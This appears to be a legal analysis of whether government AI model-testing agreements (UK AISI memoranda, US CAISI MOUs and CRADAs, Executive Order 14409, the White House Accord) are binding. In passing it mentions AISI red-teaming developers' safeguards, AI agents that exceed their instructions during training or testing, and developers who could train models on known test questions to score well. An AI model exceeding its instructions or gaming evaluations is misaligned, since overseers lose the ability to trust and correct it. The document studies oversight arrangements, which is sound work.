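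In a June 2025 variant, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* left resources and timelines to "subsequent agreements" and stated that the activities were without prejudice to future procurement decisions "or signed agreements". This wording makes it clearer that the detailed documents were meant to follow the statement of aims, but it does not show that anyone signed them.

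A better reason to think that AISI has binding agreements with developers is that a developer would want an enforceable promise of secrecy before handing over an unreleased model, and these memoranda do not contain one. But this is an inference from commercial sense, and it supports a non-disclosure agreement much better than it supports a binding promise of access.

One small piece of evidence, however, may suggest that Anthropic did not owe AISI access under a contract. In October 2025 the company wrote of its "formal agreements" with CAISI but only of "ongoing work" with AISI. If it had owed AISI access under a contract, it could have used "formal agreements" for both. But the wording comes from an announcement about a new office in Tokyo and may not have been chosen with contract law in mind.

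### Duties that apply without a contract

Statutes bind both sides whatever they sign. Data protection is the clearest example. DSIT and the developers must comply with the UK GDPR, the main British law on personal data, so Google's statement that it will comply adds no legal obligation. In his answer about OpenAI, Narayan said that the memorandum gave the company no access to public data. He added that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can investigate and take enforcement action, and that people whose data is misused have their own legal recourse.

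The Google DeepMind memorandum goes a little further, because the parties will not process personal data between them without "an appropriate data sharing agreement". The UK GDPR already requires a written contract where one organisation handles personal data on another's behalf. In some other cases the law is less strict, and there the sentence only states what the parties intend. Much of AISI's testing, such as asking a model how to make a nerve agent, probably involves little personal data, though a study of how customers use a model might include some.

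Procurement law works in a similar way. In the memorandum, DSIT "intends" to follow the law in future purchases, but it must do so anyway, and it could not lawfully have promised Google a contract in return for access to models. This protection has a gap when a company offers help for free. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a government source who told *The Guardian* that a separate arrangement with Google Cloud had not gone to public tender because no money was changing hands.

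Even a non-binding document has some practical legal importance under computer misuse law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer system without authority. AISI's researchers spend much of their time trying to get past developers' safeguards, and the developer's consent helps make this lawful. A developer can give that consent without making a contract, just as a householder can invite someone in without promising to invite them again. The published memoranda are too general to show which systems AISI may attack, so the researchers presumably get more specific permission elsewhere.

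### Memoranda in Australia and Japan

The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, the day the parties signed it. The safety clause has no operative verb of its own. It lists "Technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions", including Australia's AI Safety Institute, as one of the ways in which an earlier paragraph says the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts". Like the British memorandum with Anthropic, it does not mention giving the institute a model.

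The parties describe the Australian memorandum as "a statement of intent" that is "not intended to have legal effect". An English court would read this the same way as "not legally binding", and an Australian court presumably would too. The other terms are more careful than those in the British memoranda, which mention preferential treatment only in procurement. The Australian text says Anthropic will get none in procurement, grants "or regulatory decisions". Including regulatory decisions matters because a company might hope that cooperating with a body of safety researchers will lead to gentler regulation. The text also allows the parties to make separate arrangements on particular subjects, but states that it does not commit them to any.

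Anthropic described the memorandum in stronger terms than the text supports. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), the company says it will share its findings on models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The phrase "technical exchanges and collaborations" could include both, but the clause requires neither.

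Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute on 29 October 2025. The institute's notice, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), gives the title, the date and a short summary, but not the clauses. In the summary, the parties agree to exchange information and good practice on methods that companies use to evaluate their models. This is narrower than testing, since two organisations can compare methods without either showing the other a model. Without the clauses, readers cannot tell whether the memorandum has a disclaimer, so its legal effect remains unknown.

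### Statements of intent or publicity

Ministers defend the British memoranda as a way to build relationships with companies that the country depends on. Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords in October 2025 that the government was forming partnerships with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to secure "resilient access" to their capabilities and influence over how those capabilities develop (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On this view, a short document without legal force is useful because the parties can sign it quickly and work out the details later.

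Some later events fit this account. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for the government's website, and Anthropic said the project built on the February 2025 memorandum. ElevenLabs began research with AISI in February 2026, and four months later signed a memorandum extending its cooperation with the government to public services and skills. On the testing itself, Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of vulnerabilities with AISI's help before releasing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective", although it depends on developers' goodwill.

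The testing began before the memoranda were signed, so they deserve little of the credit for it. According to Anthropic's Tokyo announcement, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in November 2024, three months before the company signed with DSIT. OpenAI's memorandum refers to an "existing partnership" with AISI, and Google DeepMind had already been working with the institute for two years. The memoranda may have helped to keep these relationships going.

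Critics see the memoranda mostly as publicity. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail", as Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reported. Kirkwood objected to the combination of informality and secrecy about how the government had reached the deal. DSIT's own press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, stated in the notes for editors at the end that the memorandum was not legally binding.

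The critics also have some evidence that little has been delivered. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that DSIT, in answer to a freedom of information request, confirmed it had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI memorandum. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) records a minister saying in February 2026 that work on the Google DeepMind memorandum was still in its early phases "for many commitments". That memorandum had been published only two months earlier, so the minister's statement is weak evidence of slow delivery. DSIT's answer does not mean that AISI had stopped testing OpenAI's models, since "trials" most naturally refers to trying out AI tools in public services.

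Computing attributed the lack of targets in the OpenAI memorandum to its voluntary, non-binding status. The explanation is unconvincing, because that status made it safer to be precise. OpenAI could have said which models it expected to submit and how early AISI would get them without risking a lawsuit, and Parliament could then have asked whether it had followed through. The critics' complaint about vagueness is therefore stronger than their complaint that the memoranda are not binding, since outsiders could at least see when a company had broken a precise promise, even an unenforceable one.

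The wording of the memoranda does not help predict who will submit a model. Anthropic's memorandum provides that it "will continue" its collaboration, but the company did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI's memorandum provides only that the two "may" expand their partnership, yet AISI had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

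## The legal form of the United States agreements

The full text of the British memoranda is public, but no text of an American testing agreement from either 2024 or 2026 is known to be. There is also no known official statement on whether the American agreements are binding or which statute authorized CAISI to make them. Their legal form must therefore be inferred, mostly from their labels and from the kinds of agreement that federal law lets CAISI make.

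### What officials and companies have called them

In 2024 NIST called the Anthropic and OpenAI documents memoranda of understanding that set a "framework" for access, a term that could describe a contract or only a plan. NIST also referred to evaluations "conducted pursuant to these agreements", so the American memoranda probably dealt with testing more directly than the British ones do, though they could have described testing in detail without obliging anyone to carry it out.

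The renegotiated agreements kept their label, as the spokesperson quoted by Axios in May 2026 called them "updated MOUs". The documents that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed have no public label. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, uses only the general word "agreements". CAISI may well have offered all five companies the same terms, which would be easier to administer, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

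The closest thing to an official description of the agreements' legal effect is the word "voluntary" in the Commerce Department's June 2025 list of tasks for CAISI, which appears in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The word means that companies choose whether to sign, as they do with nearly all their contracts. It does not settle whether an agreement is binding once a company has signed it.

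Some journalists have been more definite. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements", but cited neither their text nor an official. She probably relied on what the term "memorandum" usually means. She also contrasted a voluntary memorandum with SB-1047, a California AI bill that would have penalized violations. The contrast is accurate, but the memoranda could still be contracts, because a party that breaks a contract normally owes compensation, not a penalty.

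The companies' own statements are no more conclusive. In a post on X quoted by SC Media, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had reached an agreement "for pre-release testing of our future models". This could mean that OpenAI had promised testing of models that did not yet exist, or that it had agreed to a framework under which it would decide each time. Altman had no reason to distinguish between the two in a post on X.

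CAISI's other agreements are better evidence. In March 2026 it made an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that its owner keeps private. They planned to research ways of evaluating AI systems while the models, data or test questions stay confidential. NIST called the document a CRADA in the title of its announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). CAISI's agreement with Scale AI is also a CRADA. If NIST normally uses that name when it applies, its use of "memorandum" for the Anthropic and OpenAI documents suggests that they are not CRADAs.

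CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under it, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI systems on a platform that GSA runs for other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. This memorandum does not help to classify the testing agreements, because a CRADA needs at least one party from outside the federal government and so was not an option for CAISI and GSA.

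### A memorandum, with or without an NDA

The simplest possibility is a memorandum with no enforceable promises on either side. This would suit an agency whose name, leadership and instructions keep changing. A developer could sign quickly, and CAISI could revise the document when a new commerce secretary wanted something different. It would hardly matter who had actual authority to bind the government, because the document would not bind it.

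A bare memorandum need not contain a disclaimer like the British ones, but without one, the government or the developer could argue that the document met the Federal Circuit's test for a contract. NIST described the 2026 agreements as flexible, which would count somewhat against that argument, because the parties may have wanted to be able to change the work without breaking a promise. But a binding contract can also be flexible, for instance by letting the parties agree on a new test plan for each model.

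The parties could add an NDA to give the developer a promise of secrecy that a memorandum alone does not provide. The official who signed it for CAISI would need actual authority to bind the government. The developer could stop submitting models at any time, but CAISI would still have to protect what it had already learned.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want a promise of confidentiality in 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved when Tom's Hardware reported on the renegotiated agreement in May. Because other agencies' evaluators may take part in CAISI's tests, a company in a dispute with one department would want CAISI to state in writing what it could pass on to other departments. That makes an NDA likely, but nobody has publicly confirmed that one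 exists.

### Who may sign a CRADA

A CRADA is more formal. Congress created it in 1986 to help companies use work done in federal laboratories, which is why much of the law concerns patents. The rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A federal agency may permit the director of a government-operated laboratory to make CRADAs on the agency's behalf. The other party can be almost anyone, including a company, a university, a charity or a state government.

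NIST plainly qualifies as a laboratory, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, does not have to. The Commerce Department can therefore allow the director of NIST to sign, which gives the director the actual authority that an ordinary agency official might lack. If the head of the department wants a chance to reject or change CRADAs, each agreement must allow 30 days for this after the department receives it. A department that rejects or changes an agreement must explain its decision to the laboratory in writing.

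This chain of authority could matter if the White House takes over more of CAISI's work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They were to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Neither man runs a federal laboratory, so neither could make a CRADA with a developer under this section. The director of NIST presumably still could, even if the testers took their daily instructions from the White House.

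A foreign developer can also sign a CRADA. The laboratory must prefer businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture resulting products substantially there. If a company is under foreign control, the laboratory's director should consider, where appropriate, whether the foreign government concerned lets American organisations make similar agreements. These rules affect which partners a laboratory chooses but do not require anyone to submit a model.

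### What each side contributes

By definition, both parties to a CRADA contribute something towards "specified research or development efforts". The government can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources, but it cannot give the partner money. The partner can provide any of these and can also pay the laboratory.

Model testing would fit this definition fairly easily. CAISI would supply evaluators, test questions and perhaps a classified facility, while the developer would supply access to the model and its engineers' time. Neither would have to pay the other. In American contract law, each side's contribution could be consideration for the other's. In Spectrum Sciences v United States, a dispute over secrecy, the Court of Federal Claims enforced a CRADA as a contract.

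If CAISI instead paid a developer its usual commercial price for access to a model, the transaction would look like a procurement contract, which is a different legal category. The government uses procurement contracts mainly to buy goods or services for its own benefit, and generally must follow rules on competition between suppliers. A CRADA is for joint research, and the laboratory can choose its partner without such a competition. Section 3710a also excludes "cooperative agreements" from the definition of a CRADA, despite the similar name. Under a cooperative agreement, the government transfers money or something else of value to support a public purpose and takes a substantial part in the work.

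The funding rule creates a possible conflict of interest. A laboratory may accept funds from its partner and use them to hire people for the project, outside the agency's normal limits on staff numbers. This could appeal to a centre as small as CAISI, but a developer would then be paying some of the people who examine its models. Congress did not forbid a company to fund research on its own product, but an agency that uses CRADAs must review its standards of conduct for conflicts of interest, especially where current or former employees negotiate the agreements. NIST's announcements do not mention any payment by a developer to CAISI.

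### Who gets the inventions

The rules for an invention made under a CRADA depend on whose employees made it. If only the developer's employees made it, the developer may keep it. In exchange, the developer normally gives the government a permanent free licence to use the invention for research and other government purposes.

If a CAISI researcher and a developer's engineer jointly invent a filter that detects requests for help with a cyber attack, CAISI's laboratory must give the developer the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, such as commercial chat systems. The laboratory may also agree in advance to transfer its rights in the invention, and may ask for reasonable compensation where appropriate. In either case, the government keeps a free licence, so it could use the filter in federal agencies' systems.

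The government also keeps march-in rights over an invention that the laboratory has transferred or licensed exclusively. These let it, in exceptional circumstances, require the developer to license the filter to another company, or grant that licence itself. One permitted ground is a health or safety need that the developer is not reasonably meeting. A filter that blocked cyber attacks might conceivably qualify if the developer refused to let others use it. The developer could challenge the decision through an administrative appeal and then in court.

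These patent rules do not give the government a licence to the developer's model, because they apply only to inventions made under the agreement and the developer built the model before joining the project. The rules might not cover most of what CAISI produces either. For example, a finding that a model can help find software flaws is useful but probably not a patentable invention. The separate secrecy rules for CRADAs are likely to matter more to a developer.

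Section 3710a also leaves many terms for the parties to settle. It has no general rules on who pays if a model leaks, how the parties resolve ordinary disputes, which law governs the agreement, or how a party can end it. It also does not set how many days before release a laboratory must receive a model. A developer and CAISI could therefore sign a valid CRADA that did not promise access to the developer's next model.

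### The AI Safety Institute Consortium's CRADA

NIST has used a binding agreement with some of the same developers for a different purpose. It set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, to work on how to measure AI systems. In a November 2023 notice in the Federal Register (2023), NIST invited organisations to submit letters of interest and said it would ask those it accepted to sign a consortium CRADA. Under the template, dated December 2023, members "will be bound" and pay $1,000 a year.

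Those three words make it hard for a member to argue later that it signed only a statement of intent. The public record on the testing agreements lacks this kind of evidence. The fee also fits the rules, which allow money to go from a member to the laboratory but not back. Patent rights must also follow section 3710a, so a member can keep an invention that its own staff make under the agreement but will normally owe the government a licence to use it. The statute has no general rules on liability, governing law, disputes or termination, so a member's rights in these areas depend on the agreement itself.

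The consortium agreement and the testing agreement are separate. Jackson listed OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the consortium's members in August 2024, when OpenAI signed its testing memorandum. If the consortium CRADA had already covered access to unreleased models, OpenAI and the institute would have had little need for a second document. NIST also announced the memorandum as the first of its kind, months after the consortium began.

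The consortium would be an awkward place to examine a secret model. It grew from about 200 members at its start to about 280 by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The members work in groups on subjects such as evaluation science, documentation, and chemical and biological security. NIST tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest because it will not treat the contents as proprietary. That warning covers only the application, but a developer with an unreleased model would still prefer an agreement with CAISI alone.

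In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and changed the scope of its work. FedScoop reported that existing members would not have to reapply but would be asked to sign an amendment. Parties normally change a contract this way, with the consent of everyone it binds. The parties to the testing memoranda may have followed the same principle when they renegotiated them, but parties also renegotiate documents that are not binding, so the renegotiation is weak evidence of the memoranda's legal form.

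A binding agreement may produce little visible activity. FedScoop found it unclear what the consortium had been doing since 2024, because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. Members can be bound by rules on inventions and fees without having to produce anything by a particular date. A testing CRADA could similarly combine strict patent terms with loose testing requirements.

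### Whether a memorandum could be a CRADA

An agreement titled "memorandum" may still be a CRADA. Congress defined a CRADA as "any agreement" under which a federal laboratory and an outside party contribute resources to specified research. A developer could argue that its testing memorandum meets that definition, and could cite NIST's 2024 statement that evaluations under the agreements would involve "deep collaboration and exploratory research". If the argument succeeded, the developer could claim the patent options and secrecy protection that come with a CRADA, even if the memorandum did not mention section 3710a.

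The government would have two good replies. First, the memorandum may not specify the research closely enough, especially if it leaves the choice of models and tests for later. Second, the agency may never have used its power to permit a CRADA. Section 3710a does not limit an agency's other powers, and NIST's main statute separately authorises it to make contracts and cooperative research arrangements. CAISI could therefore have made a binding testing agreement that was not a CRADA, or a non-binding one that resembled a CRADA only in its subject.

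The government's replies seem stronger where officials have consistently called the document an MOU, as they have with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the agency had meant to make a CRADA, it would probably have called it one, as it did with OpenMined and Scale AI. It is less clear whether the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are CRADAs, because NIST has not classified them.

### What would follow from each form

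To see the practical differences, suppose CAISI tests a developer's unreleased model, the two sides jointly invent the filter described above, and the developer then refuses to submit its next model. The table assumes that the official who signed had authority and that the parties added no unusual terms.

| Question | CRADA | Bare memorandum | Memorandum with binding NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer submit the next model? | Only if the agreement promises it | No | No |
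| Must CAISI keep the first model secret? | Yes, under CRADA law and any secrecy clause | Only under general law | Yes, under the NDA and general law |
| Who can use the joint filter? | The developer can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field; the government keeps a licence | Ordinary patent law decides | Ordinary patent law decides, unless the NDA covers inventions |
| Can CAISI pay the developer under the agreement? | No | The memorandum creates no duty to pay | The NDA creates no duty to pay |

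If the agreements are CRADAs, each side has enforceable duties, but the developer may not have a duty to provide access to future models. A court would have to read the research plan to decide. If the developer had agreed to supply "each new frontier model" for testing, refusing to do so could be a breach. If it had agreed to supply only models that the parties selected together, it could decline to select the next one. The developer would have a stronger claim to the joint filter than to most other things, because Congress requires the laboratory to offer the developer a licence option.

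If the agreements are bare memoranda, the developer can refuse testing, and CAISI can decline to test a model that the developer wants tested. Neither could sue the other for refusing, because neither would have broken a contract. Under ordinary American patent law, joint owners can each use a patented invention without the other's permission unless they agree otherwise. The developer would therefore have no automatic right to keep competitors from getting the joint filter through the government. An exclusive licence under a CRADA could largely provide that right within the agreed field.

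If the agreements are memoranda with NDAs, CAISI must protect the first model a company shares but cannot demand the second. This form best fits what is publicly known about the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, because it explains both why they are called MOUs and why the companies were willing to hand over sensitive models. This is an inference about those two companies, and CAISI may have used a different form with the other three.

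Every agency must keep a record of its CRADAs, so if the testing agreements are CRADAs, NIST's record should list them. If the record is complete and they are not on it, they are either some other kind of contract or not contracts at all.

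## Government frameworks and pledges that are not agreements

A testing agreement has two named parties, a developer and a government body, even if a court would not enforce it. Two of the Trump administration's main AI measures of 2026 took other forms. In June, the President ordered federal agencies to design a framework through which any developer could offer its models for testing, which amounts to an invitation. In September, he and the leaders of six companies signed a public pledge about how companies should check their own models.

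Contract law distinguishes an offer from an invitation, which only announces a willingness to deal. NIST's 2023 notice about its consortium was an invitation, because applicants still had to sign the CRADA to become members. A pledge is further from a contract, since a company makes it to the public and usually asks for nothing in return.

### Whom an executive order binds

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work under him, who must follow it as far as the law allows. A private company has to obey it only if the Constitution or an Act of Congress gives the President power over what the company does. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not order his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a wartime strike, because neither gave him that power.

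President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, using power Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cites no such statute, only the President's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". All the duties it imposes are on officials and agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, likewise describes the order as directing agencies.

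The September order on the term "Super Intelligence" likewise puts no obligation on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump later posted that the White House considers anyone who keeps saying "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but a company that keeps using the term breaks no law by doing so.

### Executive Order 14409 provision by provision

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was a cut in the government's period of early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Much of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against cyber attacks. Section 3 deals with testing.

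Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, but must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order gives NIST's director a consulting role in designing the scheme, but does not name him among the people to consult about a particular model. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews because of its technical expertise.

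The threshold is narrower than CAISI's own work, which also covers biological and chemical weapons. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Designation also has no direct legal effect on the developer, because the order does not restrict what a company may do with a covered model or how soon it may release it.

Under section 3(b), the agencies had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Developers "would be able to" use it to do three things:

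- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end at a limited release to selected organisations, and the public release might come much later. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days would still be within the order's terms. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* omits both qualifications in its opening summary, which gives the period as 30 days before deployment.

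Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The President left the agencies and the developers to decide what those requirements are. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine the terms closely before opting in.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops the NSA from citing section 3 as its legal basis for blocking a release, but it does not prohibit licensing in general. Section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, Congress could pass a licensing statute, and the President could amend his own order.

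Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, provides that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its officials "or any other person". A developer could not sue under the order if the NSA kept its model for 45 days, and neither could a hospital that was turned down as a trusted partner. The clause also protects developers, since nobody can use the order to sue a company for not participating.

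### How a developer could still bind itself

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a meeting on 4 August. The administration finalised the framework that month but has not published it. A developer that takes part will presumably have to sign something, if only because section 5(c) prevents it from relying on the order to protect its secrets.

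Suppose a developer and the NSA sign a document under the framework. The developer promises the NSA 30 days of access and agrees not to give the model to anyone else during that time. The NSA promises to keep the model secret and to share its assessment. If the NSA's signatory has actual authority and the document has no disclaimer, it probably meets the Federal Circuit's test for a contract. A developer that released the model on the tenth day would be in breach, even though the order did not require it to wait.

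Section 3(c) would probably not help the developer, because a company that chose to promise a delay is not subject to a mandatory requirement. The developer might do better to argue that the NSA's official had no authority to bargain for a delay, since section 3(b) mentions only access. That argument would fail if the official had some other contracting power. Section 5(c) would not bar a claim by either side, because it limits only the rights that the order creates, not those in a separate contract.

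Joining could also put a developer in breach of its existing contracts. Morrison Foerster suggests that developers consider whether their agreements with partners need updating to allow for participation. If a developer has promised a customer a new model by a fixed date, a month of government access could make it miss that date. If part of the model uses technology licensed under an NDA, the developer may need the licensor's consent before showing the model to the NSA.

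### Whether the framework is voluntary in practice

Two law firms doubted in June that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the order formally imposes no obligations on developers, but asked whether the government might use its early-access period "to impose soft mandates or leverage concessions". Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" and warned that it could harden into "de facto compliance expectations". Neither firm disputed what sections 3(b) and 3(c) mean, and the text is clear that a developer does not violate the order by refusing to take part.

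The firms are concerned about the consequences of refusing. The criteria for a covered frontier model are classified, so a developer may be unable to tell whether its model meets them. A cautious company would ask, and asking would bring it into the process. The government also has a say in who becomes a trusted partner, which matters commercially if those partners are a developer's best customers. Morrison Foerster presents influence over partner networks and credibility with national security agencies as advantages of engaging early, which a company that stays out would forgo.

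Ropes & Gray also expects voluntary schemes with many participants to become standards of care. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. If every large developer submitted its models for cyber review and one did not, someone injured in an attack that used that company's model could cite the others' practice as evidence of negligence. A voluntary scheme could become obligatory in this way without government action, but this depends on wide participation and on a claimant who can prove that a review would have prevented the harm.

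Foreign developers could face pressure not to participate. Ropes & Gray notes that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in the developer's home country. A French developer, for example, might have to weigh the risk of displeasing the US government against the risk of displeasing its own.

The prediction is plausible but largely untested. Both firms wrote before the framework existed, and in late July Hess (2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The best evidence of informal pressure comes from outside the framework. If press reports are right that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers, officials can influence who sees a model without citing any legal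 power. The government also has coercive tools, such as export controls, that do not depend on section 3.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order. Trump had wanted the government to examine frontier models before their release in June, but by September he endorsed what he called "self-policing".

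The Accord has four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an independent external auditor or evaluator should check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone. Government testers have no role. An analysis on Mondaq points out that the Accord sets no qualifications or testing methods for the auditors and does not require anyone to publish their reports. A company could choose and pay its own auditor and keep the findings private.

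The list of signatories also shows that the Accord has little to do with testing agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither is among the five developers whose testing agreements NIST has announced.

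Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". "Morally binding" resembles the "honourable pledge" in Rose and Frank, which the House of Lords refused to enforce. Most of the Accord sets out what every frontier developer should do, whether or not it signed. The end is firmer. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in The Western Journal, quotes the signatories as stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

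Even that sentence is very unlikely to create a contract. The President's signature makes the government a signatory to the Accord, but the government promises nothing in return, so the companies receive no consideration. The terms are also too vague for a judge to apply, with no deadline for any of the four layers. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which suggests they did not think they were already creating legal duties.

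### Political commitments and the law

The Accord is a political commitment, but a public promise can be legally binding. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza, and that it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the inhaler, caught influenza and won her claim. The Court of Appeal treated the advertisement as an offer to the whole world, which she had accepted by using the inhaler as directed. AI companies' safety pledges lack this structure because the companies do not ask readers to do anything and do not promise anything to any particular person.

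The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are also not testing agreements. The companies committed to publish, before a summit in France in February 2025, frameworks setting the thresholds at which risks from their models would be intolerable. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. When assessing risk, they were to consider external evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". This came close to what a testing agreement covers, but no company promised to give a government any model.

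The Seoul text was more demanding than the Accord because it gave each company something to produce and a deadline for producing it. Some signatories had published nothing when the deadline passed, and anyone could see that they were late. Lateness is harder to establish for a company that has yet to appoint an auditor under the Accord.

A pledge can have legal effects that its signatories did not choose. Arnold & Porter says a company could face enforcement under consumer-protection and securities law if it departs from its public statements. The firm also expects the four layers to appear in procurement terms and supply contracts. For example, a bank buying an AI system could contractually require the vendor to have an external audit, even if the vendor had never signed the Accord.

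Keeping the promise also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Developments since October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary. They include using independent external auditors. The practices give companies more detail than the Accord does but add no duties.

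Mandatory rules are under discussion. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has 120 days to report to him on AI risks. Its reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress on 1 December, would put several of the Accord's ideas into law, including independent evaluation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published that day, cited a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her party will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto the bill. The new version would override only less strict state AI laws,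 so developers would still have to comply with any tougher state audit rules.

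## Confidentiality and control over test results

A developer may be able to hold a government institute to secrecy about its last model even if it has promised nobody access to its next one. The duty of confidentiality applies to information the institute already has, so it does not depend on a promise of future access. It can arise simply because the institute accepted the information knowing that it was secret. Depending on the country and the document, the duty may come from a contract, judge-made law or a statute.

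### Promises of secrecy

An NDA normally defines which information is confidential, what the recipient may do with it, who else may see it and how long the duty lasts. No NDA between a developer and AISI or CAISI is known to be public, so outsiders cannot check those terms for any particular model.

Under English law, a promise of confidentiality can be enforceable even if the developer commits itself to nothing. Suppose AISI promises to keep secret whatever a developer chooses to show it. At first they have no contract, because the developer has given nothing in return. If the developer then hands over a model in response to the promise, that act is the consideration, and AISI is bound by its promise. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, Mrs Carlill made the company's offer binding in the same way, by using its inhaler.

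AISI also has information to protect. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it explained that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them. Under an NDA that bound both sides, AISI could show a developer exactly where its model had failed and forbid the developer to use the questions in training.

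### Breach of confidence in English law

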